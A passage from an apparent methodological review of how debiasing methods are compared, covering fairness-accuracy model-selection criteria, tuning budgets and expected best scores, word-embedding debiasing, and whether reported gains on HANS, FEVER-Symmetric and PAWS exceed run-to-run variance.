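If one method's frontier lies above another's everywhere, it is the better method at any strength. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, plotted the frontiers of four methods and found that they cross, so each comparison holds only over part of the range. Authors usually get around this by picking one model per method and comparing those. Han and colleagues found five kinds of criteria in earlier papers:

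- Minimum loss keeps the model with the lowest loss.
- Maximum utility keeps the model with the highest task score, such as accuracy.
- Visual choice means that the authors look at the curve and pick a point by eye.
- Constrained choice keeps the fairest model above a minimum accuracy, or the most accurate one above a minimum fairness.
- Minimum distance keeps the model closest to an ideal point with the best possible accuracy and fairness.

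The first two don't account for fairness, so they tend to keep a model with very little debiasing. A choice made by eye is hard for others to repeat, and it lets researchers pick the point where their method looks good. A constrained choice is repeatable, but someone has to set the limit.

The distance to the ideal point (DTO) is the measure that the *fairlib* library offers for choosing checkpoints. For accuracy a and fairness f, both in percent,

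DTO = √((100 − a)² + (100 − f)²)

Improving one score without lowering the other always reduces the distance, so the closest model is on the frontier. The formula also fixes how much accuracy a gain in fairness is worth, and that rate changes along the curve. Near any given model, one point of accuracy counts as much as (100 − a)/(100 − f) points of fairness. That is 0.43 points at 82 percent accuracy and 58 percent fairness, and 1.43 points at 70 percent accuracy and 79 percent fairness. A hospital or an employer might want quite different rates. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the distance assumes no preference between the two scores and suggest adding weights where there is one.

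### Four methods under seven criteria

To test how much the criterion matters, Han and colleagues compared INLP with plain adversarial training and two variants of it on the occupation task from *Bias in Bios*. The diverse variant uses several discriminators, with a constraint that pushes them to learn different things, and the augmented variant also gives its discriminator the person's occupation. The four groups combined gender with whether a person's home country is wealthy. Fairness is 100 minus the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates. The undebiased model had about 82 percent accuracy and a fairness score of about 58.

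They picked one trained *fairlib* model per method under each of seven criteria, using the development set. The table gives each chosen model's distance from the ideal point on the test set. Smaller is better, and the best result in each row is in bold.

| Criterion for choosing the model | INLP | Adversarial | Diverse adversarial | Augmented adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
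| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, with fairness up at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy, with fairness up at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, with accuracy down at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness, with accuracy down at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

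Every method is best under at least one criterion. Augmented adversarial training is best under three and worst under three others. INLP drops from first to last when the criterion changes from highest accuracy to smallest distance, although its own distance is 41.9 under both.

Some of these reversals come from which models are chosen. Under the highest-accuracy criterion, all four chosen models have between 81.3 and 81.5 percent accuracy, close to the undebiased model's 82 percent. INLP ranks first because its model has a fairness of 62.4, against 58.6 to 59.5 for the others. The criterion therefore compares the methods at settings where they barely debias.

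The highest-fairness criterion has the opposite fault, since it can select a model with very low accuracy. The INLP model it selects has a perfect fairness score of 100 but an accuracy of 29.8 percent. A program that labelled everyone a professor would score about the same, since professors make up 29.9 percent of the training biographies. It would have no gap between groups because it would label every professor correctly and everyone else incorrectly, whatever their group. Diverse adversarial training ranks first under this criterion mainly because its fairest setting still has 61.8 percent accuracy.

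A limit can also cause a sudden jump in a method's distance from the ideal. When the criterion required fairness to rise by five points, the most accurate INLP model that qualified had an accuracy of only 53.8 percent. This raised INLP's distance from 41.9 to 52.6, while all three adversarial methods came closer to the ideal than under the highest-accuracy criterion.

The order also depends on where the ideal point is set. Han and colleagues set it at 100 percent on both scores for this table, but they also consider the undebiased model's accuracy a sensible choice for the ideal accuracy, because debiasing rarely improves on it. The models in the first row have the following accuracy and fairness, and the last column shows the distance recalculated with an ideal accuracy of 82 percent.

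| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Distance, ideal accuracy 100 | Distance, ideal accuracy 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 64.6 | 83.7 | 39.0 | 23.8 |
| Diverse adversarial | 68.1 | 79.5 | 37.9 | 24.8 |
| Augmented adversarial | 69.7 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 24.5 |

Plain adversarial training moves from last of the three to first. An ideal accuracy of 100 puts more weight on lost accuracy, and plain adversarial training has lost the most.

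Some of the differences within a row may also be due to chance. In the first row, the augmented and diverse methods are one point apart, but across runs their accuracies have standard deviations of 4.9 and 5.5 points, and their fairness scores 7.7 and 6.8. If the less accurate runs are also fairer, these variations partly cancel in the distance, but the paper gives no spread for the distance. INLP's spread appears as zero throughout, probably because *fairlib* contains only one INLP run.

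### The area under the trade-off curve

Han and colleagues propose comparing whole curves instead, by the area under the frontier. If a(f) is the highest accuracy that a method reaches with a fairness of at least f, the area is

AUC = ∫ a(f) df

A larger area is better. Diverse adversarial training scores 44.5, augmented adversarial training 44.0, plain adversarial training 43.6 and INLP 39.8. Calculating these areas doesn't require selecting a model, and moving the ideal point doesn't change the ranking because it adds the same region to every method's area.

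The area gives equal weight to every part of the curve, including the part where the model labels almost everyone a professor. Han and colleagues address this with a partial area, which covers only models above a stated accuracy or fairness, or within a stated distance of the ideal. This again requires choosing a limit, but the result depends on many models instead of one. The two scores must also have comparable scales, because a ten-point change in fairness may be small for one fairness measure and large for another.

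The area also depends on how many strength settings and seeds are tried for each method. A method tested at only a few strengths may have gaps in its frontier that good models at other strengths could fill. Because the frontier keeps the best of many noisy results, trying more settings or seeds tends to increase the area even if none of the new settings is actually better.

*Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) used a grid search over its loss weights to trace the whole accuracy-fairness frontier, then compared methods within bands of similar accuracy and fairness. This avoids comparing a fair but inaccurate model with an accurate but biased one. The bands came from the quartiles of one competing method's results, so using a different competing method would have moved the comparison to a different part of the frontier.

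Even with an agreed criterion, no one ranking of methods holds for every dataset. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared eight debiasing methods, choosing models by distance to the ideal point and varying the make-up of the training data. One task was to classify tweets written in Standard American or African American English as happy or sad. When the two sentiments were equally common, most of the methods performed about equally well, however strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated. When 90 percent of the tweets were happy, reweighting and a penalty on differences in loss between groups performed best. The study found no single best method across its tasks.

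### Comparing methods under one setting or several

Like the strength of debiasing, the batch size, learning rate and network size affect the result. A benchmark can either fix these three settings for all methods or search for good values for each method.

The Fair Fairness Benchmark, a 2023 comparison of methods that debias during training, used a single hyperparameter setting. It found that HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence on the protected attribute, had the best trade-off overall. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used the benchmark's code but varied the setting. They tested seven methods on seven datasets, all tables of personal records rather than text, with seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size for each dataset. They ran each method at three debiasing strengths and repeated the training with different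 seeds.

No method was consistently best. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, HSIC had the better trade-off under the benchmark's setting, but Prejudice Remover and DiffDP did as well or better under other settings. DiffDP penalises differences between groups in the share of positive predictions. With a very large batch and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge, while two adversarial methods that were unremarkable elsewhere gave good fairness scores.

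Ganesh and colleagues suggest reasons for some of these changes. HSIC estimates dependence by comparing the examples within a batch, so it should work better with large batches. It was not the clear winner on COMPAS (criminal records) and German (credit applications), two small datasets where the batches were also small. The benchmark hid this weakness by combining results across datasets, most of them large. LAFTR, an adversarial method that learns a new representation of the data, did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS. The benchmark turned each category into a separate input, and COMPAS has the fewest categorical features, so the representation may have been easier to learn there.

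They then searched all the settings and seeds and kept only the models on each method's frontier. Several methods had competitive trade-offs on almost every dataset, and on German all seven did. This result supports their view that the choice of setting can make one method look like the winner. But they judged competitiveness from plots, without a statistical test, and each point on a frontier is a single run. Some of those runs were probably lucky, and picking the best of many runs gives the biggest advantage to the methods whose results vary most.

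The methods still differed in training time and in how stable their predictions were. On a large census dataset, one run took 6 minutes 45 seconds with ordinary training, 6 minutes 50 seconds with DiffDP and 10 minutes 5 seconds with HSIC. Ganesh and colleagues also measured the share of people whose prediction changes among models of similar accuracy. On Adult, this share was 17 percent for ordinary training, 28 percent for HSIC and 47 percent for one of the adversarial methods.

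A search can also improve the undebiased baseline. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 12 methods on seven image datasets and tuned the baseline carefully. Of the baseline models they trained, they chose the one closest to an ideal point where each group has its best observed accuracy. For each debiasing method, they first looked for models that improved on this baseline for both groups, then chose the one with the smallest accuracy gap. Many methods did not reliably beat the baseline, but a data-augmentation method consistently narrowed the gaps without losing accuracy. The optimiser and its learning rate clearly affected fairness, while batch size and network depth mattered less.

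Tuning a baseline for accuracy alone does not give it the same chance as a debiasing method that is also tuned for fairness. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), the most accurate 5 percent of hyperparameter settings on COMPAS differ considerably in fairness. If researchers choose the baseline by accuracy and their own method by distance to the ideal point, they search for fairness only in their own method. Part of the method's gain may then be achievable by searching ordinary training runs for a fairer model.

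### Word embeddings and hard debiasing

A similar case in language processing is the debiasing of word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed vector. The original method, hard debiasing, finds the direction that separates pairs such as "he" and "she" and removes it from words that should be neutral. Later papers claimed to improve on it but often used different word lists.

*Unpacking Bias* (Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez, 2024) compared four methods on one set of embeddings, first with each method's default settings and then with the same words for every method. By default, double hard debiasing changed only the 2,000 words most associated with "he" or "she", while the others changed nearly the whole vocabulary of about 400,000. The bias measures also used many of the same words as the debiasing. In one combination of standard lists, all 40 words that the measures used to represent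 men and women were among the 44 that methods used to learn the gender direction. For the controlled comparison, Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez separated these lists and restored the vectors to their original length, which two of the methods change.

The table shows the change in WEAT, a measure of how strongly gendered words are associated with stereotyped ones. WEAT was 0.845 before debiasing, and a larger reduction is better.

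| Method | Default settings | Same words, original vector lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | −0.756 | −0.376 |
| Double hard debiasing | −0.058 | −0.317 |
| Half-sibling regression | −0.647 | −0.236 |
| Repulsion attraction neutralization | −0.677 | −0.324 |

Double hard debiasing looked almost useless by default, but close to the other methods when all the methods used the same words. Hard debiasing ranked first on all six bias measures by default, but on only two in the controlled comparison. The standard deviation between methods, averaged over the measures, fell from 0.162 to 0.053 (p = 0.04). Part of that fall occurred because most of the methods reduced WEAT much less on test words that hadn't been used for debiasing, and smaller effects leave less room for differences.

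In a second paper, *Optimization of Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings* (2024), Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez added a hyperparameter search with nested cross-validation. This procedure has two loops:

1. The outer loop sets aside part of the data, in this case words, for testing.
2. The inner loop splits the remaining data again and uses these splits to choose the hyperparameters.
3. The researchers test the chosen setting on the data from step 1, then repeat the whole procedure with a different part set aside.

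In each round, the test words are not used for tuning. The training words change between rounds, so the result does not depend on one favorable list. Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez compared methods with a corrected t-test because the rounds share much of their data, and an ordinary t-test would treat them as independent.

Many recent methods showed no statistically significant improvement over hard debiasing. Zambrano's thesis, *Towards fairer word embeddings* (2024), states this more strongly, reporting that none of the algorithms it tested was significantly better. Such tests can miss a small real gain, so the methods may not be equal, but the claimed advances over hard debiasing lack support once every method has the same words and a proper search.

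### The expected best score for a given budget

A results table usually shows the best setting the authors found, but not how many they tried. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) propose reporting the expected validation score of the best of n randomly chosen settings, for every n up to the number tried. This requires no extra training because it uses validation scores already collected during the search.

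Suppose the search tried B settings, with scores v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_B. The chance that a random draw from these scores is at most v_j is j/B (if there are no ties), so the chance that all n draws are is (j/B)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that all n fall below v_j gives the probability that v_j is the highest:

E[best of n] = Σ v_j × [(j/B)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/B)ⁿ]

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this estimate is too low on average for any n above one, because the formula allows the n draws to repeat a setting, which wastes a try. The paper's correction averages over all sets of n different settings, so the weight of v_j becomes C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(B, n), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x.

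An invented example shows both estimates. Five random settings give validation scores of 62, 63, 64, 65 and 66 for method A, which is easy to tune, and 50, 55, 60, 66 and 72 for method B, which is harder to tune.

| Settings tried | A, original formula | B, original formula | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 60.6 |
| 2 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| 3 | 65.2 | 67.3 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
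| 5 | 65.6 | 69.5 | 66.0 | 72.0 |

A is better for someone who can try only one setting, and B for anyone who can try more. The original formula underestimates B much more than A because B's best score is well above the rest. Tang and colleagues found a real case in document classification where this error ranked a simple network above a better one that was harder to tune. They also found that bootstrap intervals for the expected best score can be far too narrow. With 50 trials, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 70 percent of the time by n = 20. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) addresses this with bands that cover the whole curve with a stated probability, without assuming any particular distribution of scores.

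Dodge and colleagues found that which model performs best can depend on the tuning budget. On a task with five levels of sentiment, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of fewer than ten settings, and a convolutional network did for larger ones. After 50 settings each, the best validation accuracy was 39.8 percent for logistic regression and 40.5 percent for the convolutional network. For SciTail, an inference dataset, they estimated how many random settings each model needed to match its published accuracy. A simple word-overlap baseline needed two, and the model introduced with the dataset needed 20. With a larger budget, all the models improved substantially on their published scores, and the leading model changed as the budget grew.

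Papers rarely gave the information needed for such a check. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading language-processing conference, 74 percent reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values. Only 10 percent reported the number of trials, and only 8 percent reported the range of values searched.

For debiasing, the score in the formula must also measure bias. A curve of expected validation accuracy would favour settings that debias weakly, for the same reasons that validation accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing checkpoints. If researchers have group labels for the validation data, they could instead calculate the expected smallest distance to the ideal point.

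### Choosing between a shared setting and a free search

A benchmark with one shared setting takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and prevents authors from tuning their own method harder than its rivals. It also shows how well each method works for someone who will not tune it. But no setting is neutral. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found no evidence that any hyperparameter choice is universally fair or unfair, so there is no known safe default. The Fair Fairness Benchmark treated all its methods identically and still favoured the one that suited its setting.

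Ganesh and colleagues prefer a separate search for each method because it comes closer to what a developer would deploy. But without a limit on the search, this favors whichever method is tuned most. If researchers choose settings by HANS score, trying 40 equally good settings instead of five raises the expected best score by about one standard deviation, or 2.6 points.

Dodge and colleagues point out that a comparison with unequal budgets is still informative when the method with the smaller budget wins, because more tuning would only have increased its lead. If the method with the larger budget wins, the gain may come from the method, the budget or both. Researchers can therefore support a claim about their own method by giving the baseline at least as much tuning.

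How to define an equal tuning budget is less obvious. With 20 runs each, the baseline can try 20 learning rates, while a debiasing method that needs to try four strengths can try only five learning rates at each. Giving both the same number of hours instead can leave the debiasing method with fewer runs. At the speeds Ganesh and colleagues measured on the large census dataset, ten hours allows 88 runs of ordinary training but only 59 of HSIC.

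A separate search for each method, with an equal and stated budget, is still the better basis for claiming that one method beats another, because a single shared setting doesn't show whether a method is poor or just poorly tuned. Equal budgets don't remove every advantage, since researchers who have worked with their own method for months know which values are worth trying. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure how much this experience helps. Reporting the search range for every method at least lets readers see if a competing method's best value was at the edge of its range, where a wider search might have improved it.

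## How large the reported gains are beside run-to-run spread

A results table for a new debiasing method usually supports the claims that the method beats ordinary training and that it beats earlier methods. These claims need separate checks because the gains differ greatly in size. In the nine papers compared below, debiasing raises HANS accuracy by 5 to 13 points over ordinary BERT, but no new method beats the best earlier method by more than 2 points. HANS scores have a run-to-run standard deviation of roughly 2 to 3 points.

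### A comparison with printed spreads

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues trained every method in their HANS comparison themselves, ran each five times and reported the standard deviations. All three debiasing methods used the same bias-only model, so their results differ mainly because of the training objective and chance.

Two single runs of equally good methods differ by more than 2.77σ about one time in twenty. The mean of n runs has variance σ²/n, so the threshold for a difference between two such means is 2.77σ/√n. If the methods have different spreads or numbers of runs, the threshold is 1.96 × √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂). The last column here is calculated with this formula.

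| Method | HANS accuracy | σ over five runs | Gain over ordinary BERT | Threshold for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 61.1 | 1.1 | – | – |
| Learned mixin | 64.9 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Product of experts | 69.2 | 2.6 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 |

All three methods clearly beat ordinary training. With one run each, the learned mixin's gain of 3.8 points would have been below a threshold of 5.2 points, while the other two gains would still have exceeded it.

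Product of experts and confidence regularisation are 0.1 points apart, well below the threshold of 2.5. If Utama and colleagues had run each method once, one would have led the other by 2.3 points on average, with each almost equally likely to be ahead. Both beat the learned mixin by more than four points, which exceeds the threshold, but the learned mixin ran with an untuned penalty weight.

Utama and colleagues base their case for confidence regularisation on ordinary accuracy. On the MNLI test set, confidence regularisation kept the baseline's accuracy, while product of experts lost 1.6 points. They could submit only a few models to the test server, so for each method they submitted the model with the median challenge-set score. A single run is less of a problem on MNLI, because σ is about 0.3 points and the single-run threshold is therefore 0.8.

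They also tested the two parts of their method separately. Training on another model's predictions without the bias correction gave 64.4 percent on HANS, and reweighting alone gave 65.3. They report no spreads for these scores. If σ is 1.2, as for the full method, and each score averages five runs, the 0.9-point difference is too small to show which part matters more.

### Nine methods on HANS

Most later methods build on reweighting or product of experts. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) attaches a small bias model to the third layer of BERT and trains the two together. Product of experts normally acts only on a model's final predictions, but *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces READ, which applies a similar correction to attention, the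 mechanism that controls how much each word contributes to the representation of the others.

*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate bias model for each label. *Guide the Learner* (Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2023) measures which words the main model and the bias model rely on, and applies product of experts more strongly where these match. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of the nine papers, masks the three words that a trained model relies on most, and penalises the new model if masking changes its prediction.

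The table lists the nine methods by year. "Lead" is the new method's HANS score minus the best score by any other team's method in the same table.

| Method | Gain over ordinary BERT | Lead | Runs | Stated σ | Choice of settings and checkpoints | Rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased focal loss, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 7.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | Default settings | Mostly copied |
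| Confidence regularisation, Utama and colleagues | 8.0 | −0.1 | 5 | 1.2 | Settings known to work well | Rerun |
| Reweighting with a shallow model, Utama and colleagues | 8.2 | 0.5 | 5 | None in main table | Tuned on training data | Copied |
| Product of experts with a small bias model, *Learning from others' mistakes* | 6.3 | −1.9 | 6 | 8.1 and 5.9 on the two halves of HANS | Not stated | Copied |
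| End-to-end self-debiasing, Ghaddar and colleagues | 8.8 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.2 | Tuned on the challenge sets, with early stopping | Not stated, but they match earlier papers |
| READ, Wang and colleagues | 12.9 | 1.9 | 5 | 0.7 | Best checkpoint on in-distribution data | Mostly copied |
| Bias experts, Jeon and colleagues | 10.2 | 1.4 | 5 | None in main table | Debiasing strength set for each task | Copied for methods that target a known bias |
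| Product of experts with word attributions, Modarressi and colleagues | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6 | 0.7 | Search over 24 settings | Rerun |
| DBR, Li and colleagues | 6.2 | −0.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Copied for at least three methods |

Several papers don't report a usable spread, so applying one threshold to all the papers means borrowing a spread from one of them. The standard deviation of 2.6 points that *Mind the Trade-off* reports for product of experts is a reasonable choice. It lies within the range estimated earlier from 100 runs of ordinary BERT, and it is close to what Modarressi and colleagues measured, which was 2.7 for ordinary BERT and 2.8 for debiased focal loss. With σ = 2.6, the threshold is 7.2 points for single runs, 3.6 for means of four runs, 3.2 for five and 2.9 for six.

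**Debiasing against no debiasing.** Eight of the nine gains exceed the threshold for their number of runs, most of them by a wide margin. Whether DBR's gain of 6.2 points does too depends on the missing run count. If Li and colleagues trained DBR and the baseline once each, the threshold is 7.2 and the gain falls short. If they ran DBR once but took the baseline from a six-run average, the threshold is 5.5 and the gain exceeds it.

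When one debiasing method is compared with another, none of the six positive leads exceeds the threshold. The largest is READ's 1.9 points, which would exceed it only if σ were below 1.5. All six leads are also smaller than the gain from tuning a single setting of debiased focal loss on HANS. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did this to match a rival method that had been tuned on the test set, and the score rose by 2.7 points, from 69.3 to 72.0.

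Li and colleagues write in *DBR* that their method outperforms all the other debiasing techniques on HANS, but in their table it scores 68.6, the same as example reweighting and 0.1 below Debias Mask. A lead over the best rival also depends on which rivals are included, and they leave out the three highest scores from earlier work in the table above, which range from 71.2 to 73.1.

Differences between methods are easier to establish on ordinary data, where scores vary less. Modarressi and colleagues found that their method and product of experts with a small bias model scored almost the same on HANS, at 68.06 and 68.04 percent. On MNLI, their method scored 82.8 percent and product of experts scored 81.1, a difference of 1.7 points, which exceeds the threshold of 0.4. Their method therefore loses less accuracy on ordinary data for the same result on HANS, although it still scores 1.9 points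 below ordinary BERT on MNLI.

The combined gains of several papers can also exceed the run-to-run spread. READ's 73.1 percent on HANS in 2023 is 3.8 points above the 69.3 that debiased focal loss reached with default settings in 2019, which exceeds the 3.4-point threshold for comparing five runs with four. But READ's MNLI accuracy is 5.2 points below its baseline, compared with 0.6 for debiased focal loss. Some of the HANS improvement may come from stronger debiasing, which an older method might also achieve with the same drop in MNLI accuracy.

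### Fact verification and paraphrase

FEVER-Symmetric has two versions, and ordinary BERT scores about 55 to 58 percent on version 1 and 63 to 64 on version 2. Two papers in the table do not name the version, but their baseline of 63.1 indicates version 2.

| Method | Version | Gain over ordinary BERT | Lead | Stated σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased focal loss | 1 | 7.5 | 2.4 | None in main table |
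| Confidence regularisation | 1 | 2.6 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Reweighting with a shallow model | 2 | 2.4 | −1.0 | None in main table |
| Product of experts with a small bias model | 1 | 4.8 | −6.3 | 3.3 |
| End-to-end self-debiasing | 1 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| READ | 1 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Bias experts | 2 | 5.0 | 1.6 | None in main table |
| Product of experts with word attributions | 1 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
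| DBR | 1 | 4.1 | −4.1 | Not stated |

A σ of 2.0 is typical for version 1 and gives a threshold of 5.5 points for single runs and 2.5 for means of five. Scores on version 2 vary less. The spread of 1.3 that Utama and colleagues found for reweighting gives a threshold of 1.6 for means of five. Nearly all the gains over ordinary training again exceed the threshold. DBR's gain would fall short if it came from a single run, even against the mean of six baseline runs. In *Mind the Trade-off*, the learned mixin gained only 0.5 points on version 2, below the threshold of 1.5 calculated from the printed spreads.

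The leads are closer to the threshold here than on HANS. With σ = 2.1 for both methods, READ's lead of 2.5 points is just below its threshold of 2.6, and the 1.8-point lead for word attributions is below its threshold of 2.0. Jeon and colleagues report a 2.1-point lead for bias experts, which would exceed the threshold, but they measure it against the best method that does not target a known bias, which scores 66.0 percent. Reweighting against a known bias scores 66.5 percent in the same table, so the lead over all rivals is 1.6 points, right at the threshold.

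For paraphrase, the reported spread on PAWS is 2.3 points of accuracy for end-to-end self-debiasing. For READ it is 1.7 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Bias experts gain 24.6 points of accuracy over ordinary BERT, self-debiasing gains 13.0 and DBR gains 8.3, all of which exceed even the single-run threshold of 6.4. READ's gain of 2.7 points of F1 exceeds its five-run threshold of 2.1 if the baseline varies as much as READ does. The leads of bias experts (0.7 points) and READ (0.6) are well within what chance could produce.

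Some large differences between methods on PAWS are clearly real. In Ghaddar and colleagues' table, reweighting with a shallow model scores 57.4 percent, 10.9 points above their own method, but on ordinary Quora questions it scores five points below their method. The two methods make different trade-offs between tasks, and a higher PAWS score can come partly from answering "different" more often.

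### How far to trust the thresholds

Whether a lead counts as larger than run-to-run spread depends here on using a spread borrowed from other results. With the spreads reported for the two scores being compared, READ's lead on HANS is well above the threshold. Wang and colleagues report a σ of 0.7 over five runs, and the competing method's score of 71.2 has a σ of 0.2 over six runs, which gives a threshold of only 0.6.

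Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a σ of 0.2 for debiased focal loss over four runs, but Modarressi and colleagues measured 2.8 over six runs of the same method. If the true σ were 2.6, four runs would give a value as small as 0.2 only about once in a thousand times. The original setup may have been more stable, or the original runs may have differed in fewer random choices. Anyone who compares a new result with a copied score has to assume that the score's small spread would also hold in the new setup.

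Estimating σ from a few runs adds uncertainty. With five runs per method, a t-test would use a critical value of 2.31 instead of 1.96, which raises every threshold by 18 percent. This hardly affects gains of eight points but reverses some close results. In *Mind the Trade-off*, the learned mixin's gain of 2.5 points on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric exceeds the original threshold of 2.3 but not the corrected one of 2.7.

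The thresholds also account only for variation between seeds, not for tuning on the challenge sets. Ghaddar and colleagues disclose this tuning and call it "not ideal". To limit the advantage, they used one setting for all three tasks, and report that several other settings did about equally well.

The nine papers were hand-picked because they use the same challenge sets and span several years, so the share of claims that pass is weak evidence about the field as a whole. All nine methods fine-tune BERT-base. Li and colleagues leave prompted language models for future work, and none of these results shows how debiasing works in current prompted models.

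### What changes when authors copy scores

Copying scores from another paper saves a lot of training, but it also brings that team's code, settings and sometimes test data into the comparison. Utama and colleagues measured 69.2 percent on HANS for product of experts in *Mind the Trade-off*, but in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* they list 67.9, copied from Clark and colleagues. This 1.3-point difference is larger than their new method's 0.5-point lead in the second paper's table.

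Several papers seem to use the same baseline results for BERT without debiasing. Ghaddar and colleagues report 84.5 percent on MNLI, 62.4 on HANS, 85.6 on FEVER and 55.1 on FEVER-Symmetric. The results in *Learning from others' mistakes* round to the same four numbers. All four also appear in *DBR*, and three appear in Jeon and colleagues' table. Four independent sets of runs would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so the later papers probably copied the baseline.

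The gains in four papers would then all depend on the six runs in *Learning from others' mistakes*. The standard deviation of overall HANS accuracy across those runs is about 3 points, so their mean has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If those runs happened to score low, all four gains are too large by the same amount.

A copied score can also come from a different test set. That may be why the product-of-experts gain on FEVER-Symmetric shrank from 9.8 points in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' paper to 3.1 points when Utama and colleagues copied the score. The original baseline of 56.5 is typical of version 1 of the test set, but Utama and colleagues' baseline of 63.1 is typical of version 2.

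A table in *CausalAPM* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) mixes accuracy with F1 in its PAWS scores, which it lists separately for duplicate and non-duplicate questions. The scores for BERT, the learned mixin and confidence regularisation match the accuracies in *Mind the Trade-off*, while others match the F1 scores in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. On duplicates, the table lists BERT's accuracy, 96.9, rather than its F1 score, 48.7. For confidence regularisation with a shallow bias model, it lists the F1 score, 48.8, so the method appears to be 48 points worse than BERT when its F1 score is 0.1 higher.

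In *CausalAPM*, Gao and colleagues report that their method leads its best rival by only 0.4 points on HANS and 0.2 on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric. With σ = 2.6, a 0.4-point lead on HANS would need about 325 runs of each method to reach the threshold. The lead on version 2 of FEVER-Symmetric is larger, at 2.5 points.

Authors who copy scores must also decide which variant of a rival to copy. Li and colleagues list confidence regularisation at 67.7 percent on HANS, below DBR's 68.6. The 67.7 is for a variant that finds biased examples with a shallow model, and the same source reports 69.1 for the version designed around word overlap. The shallow-model variant is a reasonable rival, since DBR also does not need the bias specified, but the table labels it with the original method's name and citation.

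### Reruns in one codebase

Modarressi and colleagues ran the published code for competing methods and found "significant discrepancies" with the reported results, so they included only scores from their own reruns, with six seeds per method. They also replaced garbled bracket codes in the FEVER text with ordinary punctuation for every method.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, reimplemented several methods in one codebase and trained each model with five seeds. They mainly tested whether debiasing removes a shortcut from a model's internal representation, and found that methods with larger gains on challenge sets usually made the shortcut easier to detect in that representation. Their accuracy scores also provide an independent check on the original papers' results.

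The table shows each method's gain over the ordinary BERT model trained by the same team, which removes differences between baselines. The FEVER-Symmetric results are for version 1, judging by the baselines.

| Test set and method | Original paper | Mendelson and Belinkov | Modarressi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS: debiased focal loss | 7.4 | – | 3.3 |
| HANS: product of experts, trained end to end | 4.4 | – | 0.8 |
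| HANS: product of experts, small bias model | 6.3 | – | 5.2 |
| HANS: the same with ordinary loss added | 5.5 | – | 3.7 |
| FEVER-Symmetric: debiased focal loss | 7.5 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| FEVER-Symmetric: product of experts, trained end to end | 9.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| FEVER-Symmetric: product of experts, small bias model | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| FEVER-Symmetric: the same with ordinary loss added | 2.7 | – | 6.0 |
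| FEVER-Symmetric: confidence regularisation | 2.6 | 0.2 | – |

All four gains on HANS were smaller when Modarressi and colleagues reran the methods. The remaining gain for end-to-end product of experts, 0.8 points, is well below the threshold of 2.6, so their runs do not show that this method beats ordinary training on HANS. Its gain fell by 3.7 points, and the gain for debiased focal loss fell by 4.1. Both drops are slightly larger than chance would likely produce (3.3 and 3.6 points), which suggests that something in the code or settings also changed. Modarressi and colleagues do not identify a cause.

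The gains on FEVER-Symmetric held up better, and some increased. The exception is confidence regularisation, which gained almost nothing in Mendelson and Belinkov's runs. They used a bias model trained on a small sample of the data, while Utama and colleagues used one given only the claim, so their result is not a direct replication.

The reruns also change which of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' two methods does better on FEVER-Symmetric. In the original paper, product of experts beat debiased focal loss by 2.2 points. Debiased focal loss led by 0.2 points in Mendelson and Belinkov's runs and by 0.8 in Modarressi and colleagues' runs, but both leads are small enough to be due to chance.

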